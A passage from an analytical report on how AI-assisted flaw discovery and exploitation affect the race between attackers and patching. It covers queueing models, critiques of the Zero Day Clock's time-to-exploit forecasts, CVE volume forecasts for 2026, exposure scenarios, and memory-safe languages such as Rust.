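| θ | Exploits by each active attacker, who then leaves | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| κ = λ − θ | Growth in the number of attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if defenders' discovery rate (δ) and spare patching capacity (μ − γ) each exceed attackers' growth rate (κ). The number of attackers on a flaw grows roughly as e^(κt), while the chance that the flaw is still unpatched at time t shrinks at a rate set by the smaller of δ and μ − γ. If attackers multiply faster than old flaws disappear, the few flaws that last very long contribute so many exploits that the average is infinite.

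When the condition holds, the average is

D = (θλ₀/κ) × [(g − 1)/κ − 1/(μ − γ) − 1/δ],

where g = δ(μ − γ) / [(μ − γ − κ)(δ − κ)].

In the baseline, g is 10, so D = 0.667 × (60 − 5 − 4) = 34 exploits per flaw. After both sides double, there is ample spare capacity, but the attackers' growth rate of 0.55 exceeds the discovery rate of 0.5, so the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite. Cosandal and colleagues conclude that equal gains for attackers and defenders can leave defenders worse off.

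### How much depends on the example

The baseline is close to the limit, because spare capacity is 0.2 and attackers' growth is 0.15. Substituting other rates into the formula easily changes the answer.

| Change from the baseline | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Attackers' arrival rates rise by 10% | 246 |
| Both sides double | Infinite |
| Attackers double, defenders improve 2.3 times | 22 |
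| Both sides double, and defenders move effort from patching to discovery | 3.8 |
| Both sides double, and θ doubles too | 6.6 |
| Every rate doubles, including new flaws | 34 |

Defenders could avoid the infinite average by improving 2.3-fold instead of twofold, or by balancing the same total effort between discovery and patching. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of δ + μ, exploits are fewest when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity. In the doubled example, both would be 0.85, and the average would fall to 3.8, far below the baseline. This assumes that a unit of discovery takes as much effort as a unit of patching, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

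The result also holds only if AI brings in attackers faster without helping each of them work faster. Doubling θ as well lowers the average to 6.6, but only because attackers in the model leave after one exploit, so faster ones have less time to draw in others. Real attackers don't leave after one exploit. The PaperCut attacker, for example, broke into hundreds of servers and kept working on them.

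An infinite average is also a poor guide to a typical flaw. In the baseline, the average flaw lasts nine units of time, and a flaw that lasts that long attracts about seven exploits. After the doubling, the average flaw lasts 2.8 units, and a flaw that lasts that long attracts between one and two. The average is infinite because of extreme cases. About one flaw in 13,000 would last 20 units and attract some 40,000 exploits, and still rarer ones would attract far more. In reality, the number of vulnerable computers would limit these totals.

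Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, present a related model in which AI also makes new flaws appear faster. When they multiply the rates for new flaws, exploits and patches by four, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, but exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If defenders get no help from AI, exploits rise to 13.23.

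The fourfold rise occurs because everything happens four times as fast, so four times as many flaws arrive and attackers are as likely as before to exploit each one. The last row of the table above shows the same effect, with flaws arriving twice as often and the number of exploits per flaw unchanged. The exact figures are doubtful, however, because five new flaws arrive per unit of time at first and defenders can patch at most 2.5, so in the long run attackers must exploit at least 2.5, not 2.06.

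If AI helps attackers and defenders equally, whether it harms defenders depends partly on whether it creates new flaws or only helps people find old ones. If it creates new flaws, faster patching has to keep up with a growing number of them. Otherwise, there may eventually be fewer flaws left to patch.

### Testing the queue against real work

Cosandal and colleagues assume that patching times are memoryless, meaning that a job that has already taken a month is as likely to finish tomorrow as one that began today. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) examines several years of security tickets at a large logistics company, where this assumption did not hold. Ticket times clustered around seven days, probably because the company aimed to close them within a week. New tickets came in bursts, and about 110 people worked on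 them at once.

The same data show how hard it is to measure spare capacity, which the model depends on. The company went from finishing 33 tickets a day to 15, which Etcibasi and colleagues describe as a fall in capacity. But new tickets also fell, from about 200 a week to 100, so the staff may have had less to do. A manager can't tell how much spare capacity a team has from the number of tickets it finishes, unless the team is overloaded.

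The assumption that a team patches cases one at a time with fixed capacity also fails, because a single update can close many cases. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply* that the number of cases of CISA-listed flaws rose 7.7-fold in four years, while the median time to close one stayed at nine days. A team limited to one case at a time with fixed capacity would have fallen far behind.

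The most serious problem is the long tail of systems that stay unpatched for a very long time. Yun and colleagues analysed 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that the share still unfixed fell far more slowly than a constant half-life would predict. They measured how long developers took to write fixes, but installation times have a long tail too. If the share of unpatched systems falls that slowly, even slight but steady exponential growth in attackers makes the average number of exploits infinite for almost every organisation, including those that suffer few attacks. The assumption that attackers keep multiplying must therefore be wrong over long periods.

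### When attackers lose interest

Cosandal and colleagues offer a second version of their model in which each attacker draws in fewer newcomers as time passes. The rate starts at λ when the first attacker finds the flaw and decays as e^(−βt), so interest fades faster when β is larger. The number of attackers eventually falls, and the average number of exploits stays finite even if nobody patches the flaw.

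The surprising result about equal gains mostly disappears in this version. With the baseline rates and β = 0.1, the value in the paper's charts, the formula gives 1.9 exploits per flaw. Doubling both sides' rates lowers this to 1.4. At β = 0.02, the average is about 3.8 with or without the doubling, and interest takes about 35 units of time to halve, nearly four times as long as the average flaw lasts. Equal gains hurt defenders only if interest fades more slowly than that.

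Attackers' actual interest in a flaw seems to fade faster. *2026 dbir ai as catalyst*, a commentary on Verizon's 2026 review, reports that the chance of seeing a flaw exploited again falls by about half at 30 days. Many systems stay unpatched for longer than that. The evidence is thin, and attackers sometimes return to flaws that are years old. AI could also revive interest in old flaws by making exploits for them easier to write. Still, the version with fading interest fits the available data better than the one in which the number of attackers grows indefinitely.

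### Exposure and loss

A computer can be exposed for months without anyone attacking it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Exposure mainly affects the chance of success. In seven of the paper's nine models, current AI increased the expected damage. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none was the main one across the nine models. The experts Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about the number of attackers and attempts, and about the damage, than about the chance of success.

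Attack rates could matter more than timing. In the slow fleet, earlier exploits raise exposure by 8 percent. If cheaper exploits also double the daily chance that someone attacks each exposed computer, expected losses rise by 115 percent, almost entirely because of the extra attacks. In the quick fleet, the two changes together raise expected losses almost ninefold, though from a much lower level.

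The exposure formula counts day 300 the same as day 3, but attackers may be much less active by day 300. If attacks halve every 30 days after the exploit appears, the never-patched 9 percent account for about a quarter of the attacks in the long-tail example, compared with two-thirds of the exposure. An organisation mainly worried about the first wave of attacks should therefore put more effort into patching quickly than the exposure figures suggest. One running old equipment of special interest to attackers should still deal with systems that are patched late or never.

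Most flaws never lead to an attack. When attackers break in, the damage depends on what they can reach from the first machine. Few of the PaperCut break-ins led to control of a whole network.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulates how a break-in spreads through a company of 260 connected systems. Faghani assumes that overloaded staff become worse at choosing which flaws to fix first, so a backlog delays urgent patches along with the rest. In a network where a few central systems link to many others, doubling patching capacity left a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. These results contradict Faghani's conclusion that weakening connections can work better than faster patching in such a network. None of the rates in the simulation come from real companies, so the ranking could easily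 change.

Bitsight (2023) describes an established correlation between slower patching and more frequent cyber incidents. Part of that correlation may arise because organisations that neglect patches also neglect passwords and backups, so halving exposure would not necessarily halve the number of incidents.

AI's effect on the number of attacks is harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks but that its effect on their frequency is unknown, partly because defenders may be detecting more of them. A company can measure its own uptake curve and make a reasonable guess at T, but it has no comparable data on how many more attackers will try.

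## Forecasts of the race and how they have fared

The best-known forecast of the race between attackers and patching is that the average time from disclosure to exploitation will shrink to one minute by 2028. It relies on data that make recent exploitation look faster than it was. Forecasts of how many flaws would become public have been much too low. The leading forecast was about 59,000 CVEs in 2026, but the count passed 100,000 in November. Attackers are also using more flaws, but only 45 percent more by one count. For an organisation that takes weeks to patch, even that increase adds more exposure than faster exploits do.

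### The Zero Day Clock

Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig, created the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that tracks time-to-exploit. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* describes an early version, which drew on 3,515 CVE-exploit pairs. The site projected that time-to-exploit would fall to one hour in 2026 and one minute in 2028.

In that early period, the Zero Day Clock took the first exploit date it could find in any of several sources. One of these was the day someone created a GitHub page for a proof of concept, so some of the "exploits" were not attacks. The project then fitted an exponential curve to the median delay for each year:

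delay = a × e^(−b × (year − 2018)).

Here a is the delay in 2018, and b sets how fast it shrinks. The project fitted both by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data.

The table shows the figures from Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* (May 2026). The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest 5 percent of delays. The last column shows a new fit of the formula to the medians, with a = 794 and b = 0.62.

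| Year of CVE | Exploited flaws | Median (days) | Trimmed mean (days) | Exploited by publication day | Fitted curve (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 794 |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 613 | 22% | 425 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 228 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 122 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 65 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 35 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 19 |
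| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 54% | 10 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% | 5 |

The curve accounts for almost 99 percent of the variation in the medians, mainly because it fits 2018, 2019 and 2020 well. Those years have the largest medians, and least squares gives most weight to the largest numbers. The curve is far too high for every year since 2023.

The formula also doesn't produce the Clock's forecast. Extended into the future, it reaches one day in 2028, one hour in 2033 and one minute in 2040. The Clock's dates of 2026 and 2028 must have come from a different curve or different data, so neither the formula nor its good fit to the medians is evidence for them.

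Early versions of the Clock also changed every negative delay to zero before taking the median. This didn't affect the median while fewer than half of the flaws were zero-days. Once more than half were, the median stayed at zero, and would have done so even if attackers had begun taking twice as long to exploit patched flaws. An exponential curve can't describe such a series, because it approaches zero without ever reaching it.

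### Brian Martin's objections

Brian Martin, who writes as Jericho, likes the idea of the project but criticises its data in *Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter*. He has a stake in the argument because he works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with some of the Clock's sources, but readers can check most of his objections without VulnDB.

He found two definitions of time-to-exploit on the site. One measured the time from a CVE's publication to confirmed exploitation, and the other measured the time from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. The two measurements can differ by months. The site also counted "weaponized exploits" without defining the term, which could mean code that works, code that works reliably or code that attackers have used.

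CVE dates are a poor record of when flaws were disclosed. Martin's extreme example is CVE-1999-0145, a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983. So the Clock, like VulnCheck, can count a flaw as exploited by the day its CVE was published even if the vendor had already warned its customers. This may partly explain why the Clock showed 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB only 89, though the two databases also cover different flaws.

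Martin's most damaging objection is that few organisations kept dated records of exploitation in the early years. CISA's catalogue opened in November 2021 (Martin puts it almost a year later). If attackers used a flaw the week it was disclosed in 2018 but its first dated record is that catalogue, the delay appears to be about three years or more. Missing records therefore make the early delays look longer, while right truncation makes the recent ones look shorter because late attacks haven't happened yet, so both errors make the fall look steeper.

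He thinks the chart shows "more of a data skew than anything else" and doubts the one-minute forecast. But he accepts that AI could change the trend by making complex exploits quicker to write.

### What the Clock measures now

The Clock later switched to confirmed exploitation as the end point and stopped using GitHub pages to calculate delays. According to the Zero Day Clock, the revised method includes only flaws in CISA's or VulnCheck's KEV catalogue. It still takes 19 percent of its dates from a VulnCheck database of exploit code, mainly for flaws from before 2022. The early delays therefore partly measure the time until someone published exploit code, while the recent ones measure the time until someone detected an attack.

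The project also published instructions for repeating its calculations and had an independent agent audit them. All the checks passed, but they covered only the arithmetic and the rules for selecting flaws, so they could not show whether a date in a catalogue was the date of the first attack.

The revised site warns that truncation lowers its recent figures, but some readers missed this. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reported that no vulnerability from 2026 remained unexploited after six weeks. The chart contained only flaws that attackers had already exploited, and most had been public for a few months at most. By then the site had moved its one-hour forecast to 2027.

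*Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026) reports that the trimmed mean time to exploit was minus 23 hours on 21 August. Gerlach is wrong to argue that truncation can pull an average towards zero but cannot make it negative. A mean calculated before the later attacks have happened can be negative, then turn positive once they are counted. Suppose that attackers will eventually exploit 40 of a year's flaws, ten of them 10 days before disclosure and 30 of them an average of 100 days after it. The final mean will be 72.5 days. But if an analyst calculates the mean when attackers have exploited only five of those 30, an average of 10 days after disclosure, it will be minus 3.3 days.

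The original forecast was literally correct, because the average of minus 23 hours is below one hour. But the average was negative because zero-days dominated the flaws counted so far, so it does not establish that attackers were turning patches into exploits within an hour.

In September the investment firm a16z used the Clock's data to project that the one-minute mark would be reached in 2027. Strike's *1 minute* notes that the Clock then revised its method again and that its figures fell considerably.

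By September the Zero Day Clock led with separate counts of published and exploited flaws, and stated that its exploitation dates are the days a catalogue listed each flaw. One of its charts now uses the same 90-day follow-up for every year's flaws, which removes the truncation problem. In the newest period on another chart, a catalogue had listed 134 of 485 flaws (28 percent) on or before the day their CVE entries appeared. That share is well below the 68 to 73 percent the site showed in the spring and close to VulnCheck's 23 percent for the first half of 2026.

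Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, chose different flaws and found even longer delays. Across 1,732 flaws in CISA's whole catalogue, the median time from publication to listing was 242 days, and 45 percent took more than a year. These figures overstate the typical delay because CISA listed hundreds of old flaws in bulk when it started the catalogue. Still, a forecaster using largely public data on the same kind of event could start from a median of either zero or eight months.

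### Does public exploit code bring attacks forward?

Another way to forecast the effect of easily produced exploits is to look at what happened when attackers got exploit code early. Kenna Security, a company that helped customers rank flaws, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied this before AI could write serious exploits. They found that exploitation came 98 days earlier, on average, when exploit code appeared before the patch.

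If the early code caused the whole difference, AI could make attacks that used to come three or four months after a patch come almost at once. An attacker who can use AI to produce an exploit on the day of disclosure is in much the same position as one who finds working code online.

The difference could have other causes, though. Easy flaws in popular software attract both researchers, who publish exploit code, and attackers, who would have written their own. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and attackers exploit them on day 20, while the other half are hard and attackers exploit them on day 150. Researchers publish code before the patch for 90 percent of the easy flaws and 10 percent of the hard ones, but the code has no effect on attackers. Attackers would still exploit the flaws with early code 104 days sooner, on average, than the flaws without it.

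Attacks can also lead to the publication of exploit code, because researchers study zero-day attacks and may publish code before the vendor has a patch. Public code also helps security companies write rules for detecting the exploit, so they may record the first attack sooner even if the code had no effect on when it happened.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers with exploits for many similar flaws could publish a random half immediately and the rest three months later. But this would expose organisations to attack, so it is unlikely to happen. The next best approach is to compare flaws of similar difficulty in similar products.

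Newer figures have the same weakness. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers exploited 91 percent of flaws with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours, and in the fastest case within 35 minutes. The 91 percent cannot apply to every flaw with public code, because VulnCheck's counts for 2025 imply that attackers exploited at most about 4 percent of those by the end of the year. CrowdStrike presumably counted only flaws it had chosen because attackers were exploiting them. For such flaws, it is sensible to plan for exploitation within two days.

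The exploitation records do not yet show a shift of 98 days. If AI-written exploits had moved many attacks from the fourth month to the first, the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication should have jumped, but VulnCheck found it nearly unchanged in early 2026. Attackers may not have been using AI widely enough by then, or they may have been in no hurry to attack most of the flaws they used to exploit late.

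### The number of published flaws

Forecasts of CVE volume are easier to check. FIRST, the association that publishes EPSS scores, issued its forecast for 2026 in February, one of the few in this field with a date, a quantity and a stated probability. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) gives a median of 59,427 CVEs, with a 90 percent chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673.

FIRST's forecast was almost exactly on course in the first four months of 2026, judged by the published median that SecureWorld reported. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 CVEs in that period, a pace of about 61,000 a year. Gamblin reports that this was 46 percent above FIRST's forecast, but he compares it with a predicted total of 43,757, which is far below the published median.

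Publication of vulnerabilities then sped up. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Greig (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August.

By VulnCheck's count, the 2026 CVE total passed 100,000 in November. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

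| Forecast for 2026 | Made in | Predicted CVEs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST, median | February | 59,427 | Total 69% higher by 13 November |
| FIRST, 90% range | February | 30,012–117,673 | Total still inside the range in mid-November |
| Gamblin | May | 65,632 | Passed by September |
| FIRST, update | June | About 66,000 | Passed in September |

Giving a wide range in February was wiser than giving single figures later, but the range may also prove too low. The Zero Day Clock had counted 57,883 CVEs by the end of August, so between 500 and 600 a day must have appeared from then until mid-November. At that pace, the total will pass FIRST's upper limit before the end of December, an outcome FIRST had given about a 5 percent chance.

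Gamblin's revision shows why the forecasts failed. He trained his model only on daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026, so it could not account for a new cause of growth. It projected 5,499 CVEs for August, about half the number Google counted. He warned that the projection assumed no change in how organisations publish CVEs. Up to April, most of the growth had come from GitHub assigning CVE numbers to flaws it had previously listed only in its own database. According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck now attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

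FIRST's longer forecasts look doubtful for the same reason. DRJ's *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* gives medians of 51,018 CVEs for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028. CVE publication would have to fall by half to match them. The same method had an average error of only 7.5 percent for 2025, so it can work well when little changes.

### More flaws, but how much more work?

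FIRST's more useful prediction was about workload. Its June *Vulnerability Forecast Update* advised software maintainers to prepare for twice as much work but expected the effort of patching live systems to stay steady through 2026, because it expected vendors to put more fixes into each new version without releasing versions more often. Microsoft's monthly Windows updates fit this pattern well.

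Gamblin also expected little extra work. He classed a flaw as needing action if CISA had listed it or its EPSS score was above 10 percent, and predicted that fewer than 1 percent of the new CVEs from GitHub and VulnCheck would qualify. His forecast may be too optimistic, because EPSS scores often rise only after attacks begin.

The number of flaws known to be exploited has grown, though more slowly than the number published. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's catalogue by 27 November, 45 percent more than the 224 it gives for 2025. (The 224 apparently covers the same months, since CISA added 245 flaws in the full year.) Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Cisco's research group Talos found that published flaws rose 105 percent over a year, while CISA's additions rose 37 percent. Google found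 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

VulnCheck told reporters in November that the exploited share was steady at about 1.4 percent. Even if the share stays there, 100,222 flaws would put about 1,400 on VulnCheck's list, compared with 884 in 2025.

FIRST was right that the work would grow far more slowly than the CVE list. But "steady" is too strong for an organisation that must treat every CISA listing as urgent, because its number of urgent flaws has risen by about a third, or slightly more, from a year earlier.

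### Will the flaws run out?

Timothée Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview, expects a rough 2026 and 2027 followed by an advantage for defenders. Chauvin's argument in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* begins with how rarely people used to look for flaws. Attackers and defenders each searched a small part of a huge amount of code, so they seldom found the same flaws, and attackers could keep nearly all of the ones they found.

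AI lets defenders search most of the code. In a hypothetical set of programs with 1,000 serious flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find 5 percent. Defenders will have found only two or three of the attackers' 50, which leaves about 47 that only the attackers know about. If defenders instead found all 1,000, they would know about every flaw the attackers found.

Defenders are worse off between these points. If both sides find 75 percent of the flaws, attackers find 750, of which defenders have missed about 188. Attackers would then have four times as many secret flaws as before, and their stock would not fall below its old level until each side found more than 95 percent. Defenders do much better if both sides use similar AI models and so find the same flaws, which Chauvin considers likely. They also do better if they get the strongest models first, as Anthropic's partners did.

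Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, probably found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. He reasons that severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right code, though there are exceptions, such as flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations. If the estimate is right, no later model can find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos Preview did.

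A second search could test how complete the first one was. If another model independently searched the same code and found 100 severe flaws, 75 of which the first search had also found, the first search had probably found about 75 percent of the severe flaws in the code. But two language models are likely to miss the same difficult flaws, so the overlap would make the first search look more complete than it was.

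Total CVE counts can't settle the matter, because people keep using AI to search code that nobody had searched before. Talos also expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Bruce Schneier, the security technologist, expects discoveries to rise and then fall. By late 2026 they had risen but not fallen. Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November than in October, a record month, but a single monthly drop is weak evidence of a peak.

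Chauvin expects the transition to be rough because each fix reveals a flaw that attackers can exploit until people install the fix. He is more pessimistic about what happens after an attacker gets in. He thinks AI agents that can move through a victim's network may remain a serious problem for a long time and could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more.

Epp argues that attackers will keep the advantage. Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse* sets out his "Verifier's Law", which holds that AI improves fastest at tasks where it can easily check its own work. An attacker's agent learns at once whether an exploit worked, while a defender's agent may never learn whether an alert was a real attack or whether a system is secure. Schneier, Heather Adkins of Google and Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic made a related argument in October 2025, warning of a possible "singularity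 event for cyber attackers".

The law applies better to some defensive tasks than to others. Defenders can run an exploit to find out whether a flaw is real, then run it again to check that a patch stops it. This test is as easy for defenders as for attackers, so it should help defenders find and fix flaws. But no quick test shows whether the patch will break a hospital's booking system, and detecting intruders remains as ambiguous as Epp describes. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect slow patch installation and poor detection, but only weak evidence that the supply of flaws will last.

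That depends largely on new code. Chauvin expects developers to have AI check their programs before release, so new software will contain few flaws. Resilient Cyber expects the opposite, because developers using AI write more code and review less of it. Neither forecast has had a fair test, since most of the flaws published in 2026 were in software that people wrote before these tools were widely used.

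### From 240 exploited flaws to 4,000

Chauvin also predicts that the gap between the flaws attackers could exploit and those they do will disappear. CISA added around 240 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, while about 4,000 CVEs were rated critical. He attributes the gap mostly to attackers' lack of time.

The ratio is a rough guide at best. CISA's catalogue leaves out many exploited flaws, and with VulnCheck's count of 884 the ratio would be 4.5. By the Zero Day Clock's count, 61 percent of the flaws that attackers used within 90 days were rated below critical. Some critical flaws are also in software that hardly anyone runs.

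Recent data are far from his prediction. Microsoft's October update fixed 1,415 flaws, by Talos's count, and rated 85 of them critical. Attackers were known to have exploited one of the 1,415, though they may exploit more. CISA's additions have risen by 45 percent, far less than the 1,600 percent increase that a 17-fold rise would require.

### Scenarios for one year

Still, the 17-fold rise is useful as an extreme case. The table combines it with the exposure formula from the previous section and three inputs: the delay before an exploit appears, the half-life of unpatched systems and the number of flaws exploited in a year. It starts from the 16 CISA-listed flaws that Verizon's typical organisation had to patch, and assumes that every computer has all of them. That assumption exaggerates the totals but does not affect the comparisons.

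Exposure is measured in flaw-days, so a computer with two exploitable flaws for one day counts as two flaw-days. The last column shows how much of the year a computer has at least one exploitable flaw, assuming flaws appear at random times.

| Scenario | Exploit delay (days) | Half-life (days) | Flaws a year | Flaw-days per computer | Time with at least one open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 43 | 16 | 916 | 92% |
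| Instant exploits | 0 | 43 | 16 | 993 | 93% |
| 45% more exploited flaws | 5 | 43 | 23 | 1,316 | 97% |
| Slower patching | 5 | 87 | 16 | 1,930 | 99% |
| 17 times as many exploited flaws | 5 | 43 | 272 | 15,567 | 100% |
| Both extremes | 0 | 43 | 272 | 16,874 | 100% |
| Quick fleet | 5 | 2.1 | 16 | 9 | 3% |
| Quick fleet, instant exploits | 0 | 2.1 | 16 | 48 | 12% |
| Quick fleet, both extremes | 0 | 2.1 | 272 | 824 | 90% |

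Cutting the exploit delay from five days to zero adds about 8 percent to the slow fleet's exposure. A 45 percent rise in exploited flaws, in line with CISA's listings in 2026, adds 44 percent. The choice of patching data matters more than either, since replacing Verizon's 43 days with the 87-day median that Poireault reported more than doubles the total.

If 17 times as many flaws were exploited, the slow fleet's exposure would also rise 17-fold, provided that the new flaws affected the same computers and people patched at the same speed. Its losses would probably rise by much less, because the average computer in this fleet already has two or three exploitable flaws at any time and an attacker needs only one that works. The extra flaws would matter most where they let attackers into systems they could not reach before, or where they brought in attackers who had lacked an exploit for that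 software.

The quick fleet's exposure could rise more than the slow fleet's. The quick fleet now has an exploitable flaw for about 3 percent of the year, and this rises to 90 percent in the most extreme scenario. That is nearly as much as the slow fleet's exposure today, even though the quick fleet patches 90 percent of its computers within a week.

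## Can prevention replace patching?

Even quick patching may leave organisations exposed, so some security specialists argue that defenders should rely less on patches, or not at all. They would instead build software with fewer flaws and design networks that limit what an attacker can gain from any one flaw. These measures can work against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. But the most thorough ones take years to spread, and none covers every kind of flaw, so they can reduce the need for patches but not end it.

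### The argument

The argument for prevention is that attackers will often have a working exploit before defenders can install the patch, and that defenders can't speed up patching enough to change that. Protection therefore has to work even if nobody knows about the flaw.

Some people take this to mean that prevention should replace patching. Zero Day Clock's *Call to Action* includes the demand "Stop Patching. Start Rebuilding." Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes proving a system correct as "the last patch you need". Galois specialises in such proofs, so it has an interest in the claim. Stefano Zanero, a professor at the Politecnico di Milano quoted by Zero Day Clock, says that "break then patch" is no longer viable.

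Others want defenders to depend less on patches. Xiao and colleagues recommend installing patches faster but think reducing the number of flaws would be a more lasting fix. In *AI Has Squeezed the Vulnerability Exploitation Clock* (2026), ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, advises companies to replace piecemeal patching with broader repairs and to expose fewer systems to attack. Schneier, Adkins and Evron warn in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch. They propose using AI to find and repair flaws continuously, ideally before the software is in use, which is still a form of patching.

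The proposal behind "Stop Patching" still requires patches. It comes from Sounil Yu, a security specialist who wants companies to run short-lived systems that nobody can modify and that they can replace at any time. Adkins says that Google tries to be able to rebuild any machine in a couple of hours. Rebuilding a machine removes an intruder, which a patch doesn't do. But a server rebuilt from the same version of a program has the same flaw, so the attacker can break in again unless someone first puts the fixed version into the template. Rebuilding is therefore partly a very fast way to install patches.

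The premise that exploits come first is true of some attacks but not most. In Anthropic's Windows test, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before Microsoft's managed update service delivered the patches to any device, and that service doesn't force a restart until day 11. In practice, attackers have been slower. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck found newly exploited in the first half of 2026, 61 percent had been public for more than a month before the first evidence of an attack. An organisation that patched within a month would have fixed most of those in time, provided a patch existed and the evidence did not lag far behind the attacks. Patching faster would have done little to protect against the 23 percent of flaws that attackers were already exploiting by the day of publication.

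The argument is therefore strongest for zero-days and for devices that never get patches. For other systems, it is a good reason to add protection but not to stop patching.

### Memory-safe languages

Zero Day Clock estimates that about 70 percent of critical flaws in large C and C++ programs are memory-safety errors. These languages let a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved, or keep using memory it has given up, and attackers can use either mistake to take control. Languages such as Java, Python and Rust prevent nearly all of these errors. Rust does much of its checking before the program runs, so it is fast enough to replace C++ inside an operating system.

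The best evidence comes from Android, where Google has written more and more new code in Rust. Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that such flaws made up less than 20 percent of Android's flaws in 2025, for the first time. The drop in the number is stronger evidence than the drop in the share, because the share also falls when people find more flaws of other kinds.

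Vander Stoep reports that Google had found one memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One flaw is little to go on, but even if the expected number were five or six, the rate in Rust would still be about 900 times lower. People have had longer to find flaws in the older C and C++ code, which exaggerates the gap, though probably not by enough to explain it.

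That one flaw never reached a public release, and another of Android's defences would have made it harmless. Android surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that programs cannot access, so the overflow crashed the program instead of overwriting other data. Vander Stoep uses the case to argue that Rust does not remove the need for other protections. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that Rust normally forbids.

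Developers have to learn Rust, but using it seems to have saved Google work afterwards. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The work was not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of jobs developers chose Rust for.

Android still needs many patches, even though Google adopted Rust early. Google fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026 (Arghire, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and another 85 in December (The Hacker News, *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE*, 2026). Two of the 85 could let an attacker run code remotely without the user doing anything. Both involve memory corruption, one in a video decoder and the other in software for phone calls over the internet,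 according to RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026). AI-assisted searches increased the number of reported flaws across the industry in 2026, so these totals don't mean that Rust has failed.

Most organisations are much further behind. Zero Day Clock cites an estimate that 20 to 40 billion lines of memory-unsafe code are in use. It also cites two Microsoft projects that rewrote 188,000 lines in Rust, which is less than 0.001% of the lower figure.

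Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that developers don't have to rewrite everything. Memory-safety flaws are concentrated in recent code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code, so using a memory-safe language just for new code quickly reduces the total. Android's figures fit this account, but they come mostly from before AI made old flaws easier to find. Galois reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview and other models to fix 423 Firefox security flaws in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Old code may therefore have been less safe than it looked. If AI eventually finds most of the flaws in old code, Google's approach will work better than before.

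Memory safety also doesn't prevent many of the flaws that attackers use. Content management systems accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026, and most of these systems and their plugins are written in PHP, which already protects against memory errors.

### Protections in processors and compilers

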